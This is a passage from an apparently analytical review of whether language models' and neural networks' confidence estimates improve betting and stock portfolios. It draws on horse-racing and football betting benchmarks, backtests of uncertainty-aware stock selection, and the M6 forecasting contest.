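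The same gap between stated confidence and accuracy also does more damage on hard questions. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time on even-odds bets and its stated confidence is 80%. A Kelly bettor who trusts that figure would stake 60% of their wealth on each bet instead of 30%, and their long-run growth rate would be slightly negative. If the model is right only 52% of the time and its stated confidence is 67%, the bettor would stake 34% instead of 4% and typically lose almost 5% of their wealth per bet.

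### Betting on the stated probabilities

Two recent benchmarks had language models stake simulated money on their forecasts. In *JockeyBench*, 29 models forecast 324 Japanese horse races run over ten days in early 2024. They could see the horses' records but not the betting odds. In most of the tests, each model wrote a program that calculated every horse's chance of winning. In a second version, nine of the models also read the evidence for each race and stated the probabilities themselves.

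For seven of the nine models, the programs' forecasts had a better average log score than the directly stated probabilities. Some of the newest models calibrated their programs from the start. GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, scaled its scores before turning them into probabilities, then mixed in a small equal chance for every horse.

Several weaker models were overconfident at first but corrected this after receiving results. In one run, Kimi-K3's first program gave its favourite horse an average chance of 54%. The model then applied temperature scaling, which cut the average to 29% without changing any favourite, and the run's log score, measured relative to giving every horse an equal chance, improved from 0.093 to 0.383. But three models made their forecasts significantly worse by rewriting their programs, partly because they were reacting to noise in a single day's results.

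To turn the forecasts into bets, the benchmark compared the probability of each race's top pick with its odds and placed a bet whenever the pick looked underpriced. All nine models overestimated their chances on the bets selected this way, in both versions. The effect is clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stated its probabilities directly:

| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's top picks | Average stated chance | Actual share of wins |
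|---|---|---|
| All races | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| Races selected for betting | 17.5% | 7.2% |

This model was underconfident over all races, but it overstated its chances by more than a factor of two on the races that produced its bets, where its estimate was furthest above the market's. An investor looking only at a reliability diagram of its top picks might have concluded that it was safe to bet a little more than the model recommended. GLM-5.3-Flash, mentioned earlier, overstated its chances by a factor of about three, stating 16.8% and winning 5.2%.

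In *JockeyBench*, GLM-5.3-Flash lost 56% of the money it staked on horses. It would have lost 55% with equal stakes on the same horses, so the paper concludes that stake sizing did not cause the loss. That is right for this experiment, but the rules limited how much sizing could affect the result. No bet could exceed 1% of the bankroll, and 96% of bets in the main test were at that limit, so the stakes were already nearly equal.

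The bets were bad because of how they were selected, but the limit on stakes kept them from being ruinous. If a horse pays ten times the stake and has a stated chance of 16.8% but a true chance of 5.2%, a bettor using full Kelly staking would put 7.5% of the bankroll on it. After 140 such bets, about as many as GLM-5.3-Flash placed in each run, a typical bettor would have 0.1% of the starting money left. With stakes of 1%, about half would remain, which is close to what happened.

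All 29 models lost money on average, and only 13 of 145 runs made a profit. A run could make a profit even when its probabilities were poorly calibrated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stated its own probabilities in six runs, one of which was profitable. In that run, the selected bets had a stated 17.9% chance of winning but won 9.0% of the time, and the three largest wins accounted for more than half of the payouts.

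*JockeyBench* also had five models repeat the task with the odds visible. Their forecasts then matched the market's almost exactly, and three of the models found no underpriced horses. Most of the apparent opportunities in the main test had come from the models' own errors.

### Betting with the odds in view

Seeing the odds offers less protection when the goal is to make money. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the odds, decades of match results and detailed player statistics, and asked them to bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. The models had to build their own forecasting methods and grow their money as fast as possible. Each model bet through the season five times.

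Every model lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost everything. Some models had learned real results from their training data, which should only have helped them. Copying the market is a good way to make an accurate forecast, which was the goal in *JockeyBench*, but a model could profit in *KellyBench* only by disagreeing with the market. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the market. A full Kelly bettor with such forecasts would expect to lose even if the bookmaker took no margin.

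Grady and colleagues found systematic errors in the probabilities of draws or unlikely winners in 22 of the 25 runs. Newly promoted teams were another weak point and illustrated epistemic uncertainty. The data included no Premier League matches for Luton Town, so any estimate of its chances was little more than a guess. In one run, GLM-5 identified the missing data as the source of its apparent advantage on Luton and stopped betting on the team. It kept betting freely on the two other promoted teams, although recent data on them were also thin. In several cases, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged an estimate for a promoted team as implausible but followed it anyway.

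The models were often worse at sizing bets than at forecasting. In nine runs the model used no principled rule for its stakes, and in seven it wrote a Kelly function but didn't use it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly, repeatedly failed to place bets with it, and eventually bet 98% of its remaining money on one match by accident. A calibrated forecast does not protect an investor who lets a language model trade from this kind of failure.

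In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it had no advantage over the market and cut its stakes to pennies for the rest of the season, which may have been the best decision in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 in one run after a series of losses. Models lost 11% on average in runs where they kept updating their methods, against 70% in runs where they never did. But the stronger models were also the ones that updated, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

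### From betting to stocks

The size of these losses is almost no guide to losses in stocks, where trading costs are much lower. Japanese racing keeps about 20% of the money staked and the bookmakers in *KellyBench* had a margin of about 5.3%, while trading a large company's stock can cost a small fraction of a percent. Bettors without skill lose steadily, but an investor who buys shares at random still earns roughly the market's return, which can hide overconfidence for years.

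The selection effect should carry over to stocks, because it requires only noisy estimates and a rule that acts where they differ most from the market's. It may be harder to detect there. A bettor can convert racing odds directly into a probability of winning, compare it with a model's estimate, and treat a large gap as a warning. An investor can't read the chance that a stock will beat its rivals next month from its share price, and so has no equally simple figure to compare with a model's estimate of 70%.

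Bets on stocks are also less independent than bets on horse races. An error in judging one race has little to do with errors in the next, so they average out over a season. Most of GPT-4o's top-ranked stocks had recently risen together. If such stocks fall back in the same week, an investor who trusted a stated confidence of 0.73 in each ranking would lose on most of them at once.

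## Do confidence estimates improve portfolios? Backtests and a live contest

Backtests on US stocks give some support for trading on a neural network's uncertainty. The gains in return per unit of risk range from negligible to substantial, and part of the apparent improvement in risk control comes from investing less. In one backtest with a tree-based model, acting on uncertainty cost money. In a year-long live contest, the teams that gave the most accurate probability forecasts did not tend to earn the highest returns.

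### Smaller positions in uncertain stocks

The most detailed favourable evidence comes from Liao and colleagues. They trained their network on US data starting in 1955, retrained it every year, and tested it from January 1983 to December 2021. One simulated investor followed the ordinary mean-variance rule and treated the forecasts as the true expected returns. The other planned for the worst expected return within each stock's confidence interval, and therefore left out many uncertain stocks. Both could buy or short only large companies with at least 20 years of returns.

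The table shows annual results for the 500 largest companies. A higher confidence level widens the intervals and makes the investor more cautious. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| Portfolio | Mean excess return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Typical share of stocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean-variance | 30.4% | 26.3% | 1.15 | 68% | 0% |
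| 25% intervals | 18.9% | 15.9% | 1.19 | 49% | 39% |
| 50% intervals | 10.7% | 8.7% | 1.24 | 27% | 71% |
| 75% intervals | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.11 | 11% | 90% |
| Equal amounts in all 500 | 10.5% | 15.3% | 0.69 | 54% | 0% |

An investor could have achieved about the same fall in drawdown, from 68% to 27%, without any confidence estimates. Putting 33% of the money in the ordinary portfolio and the rest in the safe asset would have given the same 8.7% volatility as the 50% intervals, with a mean excess return of 10.0% instead of 10.7%. The maximum drawdown would have been roughly 23% if the original loss had come all at once, and up to 32% if it had built up over many months. The worst month would have been slightly better, at −9.3% instead of −10.4%. For these companies, then, the network's uncertainty estimates added about 0.7 percentage points a year to the return, and the rest of the improvement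 came from holding less of the ordinary portfolio.

The gain was larger when the investor could choose from more companies:

| Sharpe ratio | 500 largest | 750 largest | 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean-variance | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 25% intervals | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| 50% intervals | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 75% intervals | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

With 1,000 companies and 50% intervals, using confidence estimates helped more than simply investing less. The portfolio that used them had a mean excess return of 15.6% and a maximum drawdown of 19%, compared with 12.4% and roughly 25% or more for an ordinary portfolio scaled down to the same volatility.

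How much of these gains could be luck depends on how closely the two portfolios moved together. If their monthly returns had a correlation of 0.8, the gain of 0.09 for the 500 largest companies would be less than one standard error, and the gain of 0.30 for the 1,000 largest would be nearly three.

The poor Sharpe ratios for 75% intervals are partly an artefact, because the Sharpe ratio counts large gains as risk. Among the 1,000 largest companies, that portfolio gained 39% in its best month, although its monthly volatility was under 3%. Without that month, its Sharpe ratio would be about 1.14 instead of 0.95, close to the ordinary portfolio's 1.16. The 500 largest companies had no such month, so this doesn't explain the drop to 1.11 there. Poor diversification may be one reason, since the rule typically kept only about 50 stocks.

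The same backtest also shows overconfidence about risk. Liao and colleagues scaled the ordinary portfolio to 20% volatility on the data used to build it. Its volatility in the test period was between 26% and 29%, so the 20% estimate was about a quarter to a third too low.

### Choosing which stocks to buy

Liao and colleagues' second test is more informative about whether uncertainty helps to pick stocks. A manager who can't sell short buys equal amounts of up to 100, 200 or 500 stocks. One version picks the stocks with the highest forecasts, and the other does the same but only among stocks that pass the statistical test for a positive expected return described earlier. Both versions put all their money in stocks, so the one that uses uncertainty can't outperform by holding cash.

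The results below exclude the smallest quarter of companies.

| Maximum number of stocks | Selection | Mean excess return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest forecasts | 26.9% | 33.2% | 0.81 |
| 100 | Passed the test | 29.2% | 26.7% | 1.09 |
| 200 | Highest forecasts | 23.7% | 27.7% | 0.85 |
| 200 | Passed the test | 27.2% | 24.1% | 1.13 |
| 500 | Highest forecasts | 20.8% | 22.3% | 0.93 |
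| 500 | Passed the test | 25.2% | 23.0% | 1.10 |

The test raised the Sharpe ratio in every case. It also raised the ratio when the manager could buy companies of any size, though those returns are hard to trust as a guide to real investing. The stocks with the 100 highest forecasts earned 67% a year above the safe rate, mostly because the predictable returns were concentrated in small companies. Liao and colleagues advise comparing the strategies with each other instead of relying on the level of returns, because their sample covers a period in which the network's inputs worked especially well.

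The improvement in average returns is less certain than the improvement in volatility. The 200-stock and 500-stock versions that used the test had the same best and worst months, probably because fewer than 200 stocks passed in those months and both versions held the same ones. If so, part of the 500-stock version's higher return comes from concentrating on the strongest forecasts, which the manager could do without any test. The 100-stock comparison is fairer, and there the advantage disappears after adjusting for exposure to six common factors, such as company size and momentum. The adjusted return was 1.75% a month with the test and 1.76% without it.

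The drop in volatility from 33% to 27% in the 100-stock portfolio is harder to explain away. It suggests that many of the stocks with the highest forecasts were volatile and had uncertain forecasts. But a manager may not need a network's standard errors to find such stocks. Liao and colleagues also tried a cruder filter that kept only stocks whose past average return was significantly above zero. Among the larger companies, this filter raised the Sharpe ratio of the 100-stock portfolio from 0.81 to 0.92, about two fifths of the gain from the network's standard errors. Among companies of all sizes, it made the portfolio worse, while the network's standard errors still helped.

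### Sorting by the edge of a range

Several researchers, including Chauhan and colleagues, had already used a model's uncertainty in a trading rule. Allena (2021) based an investment strategy on Bayesian confidence intervals, and Liao and colleagues call this work one of the first formal treatments of the problem. According to Sanderink's summary, Spears and co-authors (2021) scaled futures positions by a factor that depended on a Bayesian network's uncertainty.

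Liu and colleagues report that, for several kinds of machine-learning model, sorting stocks by the bounds of their prediction ranges produces better portfolios than ordinary sorting. The bounds helped even when they were misspecified, so the profit is not evidence of calibration. Suppose one stock has a forecast of 1.0% give or take 2 points, and another has a forecast of 0.9% give or take 4 points. Sorted by the top of the range, the second stock comes first, at 4.9% against 3.0%. If both ranges were half as wide, it would still come first, at 2.9% against 2.0%, although the ranges would contain far fewer outcomes. An investor who used the ranges to set position sizes would still need the widths to be right.

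Rules that allow for uncertainty can also lead to opposite trades. In the version of Liu and colleagues' rule that Sanderink tested, the investor buys the stocks with the highest upper bounds and sells short those with the lowest lower bounds, so uncertainty makes a stock more likely to enter the portfolio. Liao and colleagues' investor avoids uncertain stocks. The two rules use different kinds of uncertainty, however. Liu and colleagues take their ranges from past forecast errors, which are mostly noise in returns, while Liao and colleagues measure uncertainty about the mean.

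In Sanderink's data, the sorting rule made almost no difference. The best weight for the uncertainty adjustment on the development data was 0.05, which Sanderink describes as effectively zero.

### When the best trades are the uncertain ones

Sanderink's own backtest is the strongest evidence against cutting uncertain positions. The simulated investor bought the ten stocks that the tree-based model ranked highest and shorted the ten it ranked lowest. The strongest signals tended to have the largest predicted errors, and the correlation between signal strength and predicted error was positive on more than 90% of 1,865 days.

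Even a ranking with no skill at all would show this pattern. If every stock is equally likely to finish anywhere, the average error for a stock placed at percentile $p$ (as a fraction between 0 and 1) is

$$\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2}{2}$$

This expected error is 50 percentile points at the top or bottom of the ranking and 25 in the middle. An investor who sized positions in inverse proportion to it would put half as much money in the top stock as in a middling one, however well the model could predict either. A long-short strategy makes its profit at the two ends of the ranking, so the rule would put less money into the trades that produce the profit.

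Errors in forecast returns have no such limits, so the problem need not affect an investor who uses Liao and colleagues' intervals. The geometry of ranks also only partly explains Sanderink's data. When Sanderink removed the effect of rank from the error predictor, it kept 92.5% of its correlation with the actual errors, while its correlation with signal strength fell from 0.616 to 0.317. The model's uncertainty therefore contained information about which forecasts would have the largest errors.

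Sanderink tried eight ways of using uncertainty to adjust positions and found none with a statistically detectable benefit. The best raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.23. The test covered only 15 separate months, so it can't rule out a modest gain. The predicted errors did track the actual errors. The average ranking error rose steadily from 24 percentile points in the fifth of stocks with the lowest predicted risk to 41 in the fifth with the highest.

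A stock with a large expected error can still be a good trade. The error predictor estimates how far a stock's actual rank will be from its forecast rank, but an investor cares whether the stock beats the ones sold short. In Sanderink's data, the ranking was more informative among the most uncertain fifth of stocks than among the rest, so cutting those positions would have reduced both the forecast errors and the profit.

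Sanderink's preferred policy combined three controls. It held no stocks when its measure of recent accuracy fell below a threshold. On other days it put less money in volatile stocks and cut its positions by 30% in the 15% of stocks with the most uncertain forecasts. The table compares its Sharpe ratio with those of two versions that always traded.

| Policy | Whole test | Up to 2023 | From 2024 |
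|---|---|---|---|
| Equal positions, always trading | 2.73 | 3.11 | 1.65 |
| Less in volatile stocks, always trading | 2.61 | 2.99 | 1.60 |
| Preferred policy | 1.88 | 1.93 | 0.93 |

The last column covers only five complete months, so it is weak evidence. Over the whole test, the controls reduced the Sharpe ratio by almost a third, while shrinking the largest loss during the 2024 crisis period only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

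Most of the drop in the Sharpe ratio comes from sitting out. The monitor kept the investor out of the market on 47% of days. If the investor had decided at random each month whether to trade, with the same chance of sitting out, the ratio would have fallen from 2.73 to about 1.74 on average, only a little below the preferred policy's 1.88. This fits the earlier finding that the monitor was barely better than guessing when it assessed forecasts an investor was about to trade on. Even by the more favorable measure, which uses completed forecasts, about half of the days on which it stopped trading were good ones (527 of 1,047, according to Sanderink's first paper).

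The monitor tracked the rank correlation between forecasts and returns, which can be low even when a portfolio is profitable. From January 2024 to February 2025, the typical correlation was 0.017, below the minimum of 0.04 that Sanderink had set in advance. A portfolio that ignored the warning still had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34 over that period. Its profit depended only on the 20 stocks with the highest and lowest forecasts, while the correlation depended on all of the roughly 100 stocks.

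These results may understate the value of caution, because the hindsight in Sanderink's list of stocks probably inflates the performance of any strategy that always trades them. A gate that keeps a strategy out of the market helps more when the strategy sometimes fails badly, and this one rarely did in the simulation.

### A year of live forecasts

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which 226 teams competed for $300,000 in prizes by submitting probabilities and investments before the outcomes were known. The contest covered 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) over twelve consecutive four-week periods, from March 2022 into 2023. Teams could use any method, including judgement. Most used statistical or machine-learning models, so the results are not specifically about neural networks.

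For each asset, a team stated the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the 100, from worst to best. The team also chose how much to invest in each asset or sell short. The organisers scored the probabilities with the ranked probability score:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\bigl(F_j - O_j\bigr)^2$$

Here $F_j$ is the stated probability that the asset finishes in the $j$-th fifth or a lower one, and $O_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The benchmark was 0.16, the score for stating 20% for every fifth of every asset.

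The score penalizes even moderate overconfidence heavily when a forecaster knows only a little. Suppose an asset's true chances of finishing in each fifth of the ranking, from worst to best, are 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. A forecaster who states these chances will score 0.158 on average, 1.3% better than the benchmark. One who doubles their departures from 20%, stating 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28%, scores 0.160 and loses the whole advantage, just as doubling the optimal position does under the mean-variance rule. Tripling the departures gives 0.166.

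Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, only 38 beat the forecasting benchmark over the full contest, and none by as much as 2.5%. Most teams would have scored better by giving every outcome the same probability. The median score was 0.162 and the average 0.179.

Even the 38 best teams were overconfident. When they gave an event a probability above about 30%, it happened less often than forecast, and the gap grew as the probability rose. Events they gave a probability near zero happened more often than forecast. Averaging many teams' forecasts beat the benchmark's score, which few teams did alone. One likely reason is that averaging pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle.

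The organisers judged investments by the return divided by its volatility. The benchmark for this task was a portfolio with equal amounts in all 100 assets, which gained 0.5% over the contest. It beat most teams too, with only 47 of the 163 doing better. Eleven teams beat both benchmarks, the same number as would be expected if success in one task were unrelated to success in the other.

Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. Chance alone could move that figure by about 0.17 in either direction, which leaves room for only a weak link. For the top 20% of teams by combined rank, Makridakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7, but this is hard to interpret because selecting teams by combined rank changes the relation between the two scores.

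### Why forecasts and returns came apart

Many teams did not trade on their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues inferred the forecasts that would have justified each portfolio and compared them with the forecasts the team had submitted. The average correlation was 0.32, and for a quarter of submissions it was −0.02 or lower. The contest offered separate prizes for forecasting and investing, so a team could concentrate on one. Only 26 of the 163 teams sent new entries in all twelve periods, and 39 sent one at the start and never updated it.

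Luck also had a large effect on the returns. The teams' annualized Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Over a single year, luck alone would give independent portfolios with equal skill a standard deviation of about 1. Many of the teams' portfolios held the same assets, so they were not independent, and some teams may well have had skill. But nobody could reliably identify those teams from one year of returns. The ten best investors earned 32% on average, while the portfolios that Makridakis and colleagues built from the same teams' submitted forecasts earned 5% on average.

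The contest's rules also removed the main way overconfidence causes losses. Total positions could not exceed 100% of a team's money, so no team could borrow to bet more. The performance measure, like the Sharpe ratio, ignored the overall size of a team's positions. A poorly calibrated team therefore lost points for its probabilities but not for the oversized positions they might have led to. The link between the two scores might have been stronger if teams could have borrowed money and taken positions of any size.

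Makridakis and colleagues also tested what would have happened if every team had traded on its forecasts. They rebuilt each portfolio using the team's forecasts and a standard risk model, aiming for at least as much risk as the team had taken, though the rebuilt portfolios often carried less. The table groups the submissions by forecast accuracy, measured by rank correlation with the returns that followed. The returns shown are medians.

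| Forecasts | Rank correlation with returns | Team's own portfolio | Rebuilt portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −0.24 | −12.4% | −20.9% |
| Second fifth | −0.08 | −5.2% | −7.9% |
| Middle fifth | 0.00 | 2.5% | −0.1% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.08 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Best fifth | 0.22 | 16.5% | 25.4% |

Forecast quality matters once trades follow forecasts. In the rebuilt portfolios, good forecasts earned more and bad ones lost more, but the average of the five medians barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.0%. The better risk model helped only teams whose forecasts turned out to be good, and no team knew in advance whether its forecasts would be. With a reliable estimate of its own accuracy, a team would have known when to follow its forecasts and when to hold back.

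The teams showed little sign of having such an estimate. Among the 15 best investors, the amount a team invested in an asset was essentially unrelated to how accurately it had forecast that asset. This is a weak test, since the accuracy of one forecast for one asset over four weeks is mostly luck. Makridakis and colleagues conclude more broadly that most teams took much more risk than their accuracy justified.

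### What the simulations leave out

Trading costs could remove the smaller gains. Liao and colleagues address these costs by choosing large companies but don't deduct them. For the 500 largest companies, the advantage over a scaled-down ordinary portfolio was about 0.7 percentage points a year. If trading costs 0.10% of the amount traded, extra trades worth seven times the portfolio each year would eliminate that advantage. A rule that drops stocks when their intervals widen and buys them back later could easily require more trading, although smaller positions mean smaller trades.

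Short sellers also have to pay to borrow the shares. Liao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Muravyev and co-authors in which many well-known long-short strategies stopped being profitable after these fees. Sanderink deducted 0.10% for each side of the portfolio, which came to about 1% a year. The M6 scores include no trading costs.

Researchers also choose among many versions of a strategy after seeing the results. Liao and colleagues report three confidence levels for three groups of companies. The 25% and 50% intervals beat the ordinary portfolio in all three groups, which makes a fluke less likely, but the groups overlap heavily, so the results don't count as three separate successes. An investor in 1983 would also have had to choose a confidence level without knowing that 75% would do worse. Sanderink guarded against this by fixing the thresholds before looking at the data from 2024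 onwards. That protection weakens with each new analysis of the same months, and the second paper reuses months whose results the first had already reported.

A live record would avoid some of these problems, but it is difficult to trace a real loss to miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a fund a one-in-twenty chance each month of losing 10%, the fund should expect a loss of that size about once every 20 months. To show that overconfidence was to blame, an investigator would need the probabilities the fund stated before trading, its positions, and the outcomes of many forecasts. M6 recorded all three, but only for a year and without borrowed money. Its organisers asked teams for only a brief description of their methods, because they expected professional investors to stay away if they had to reveal how they worked.
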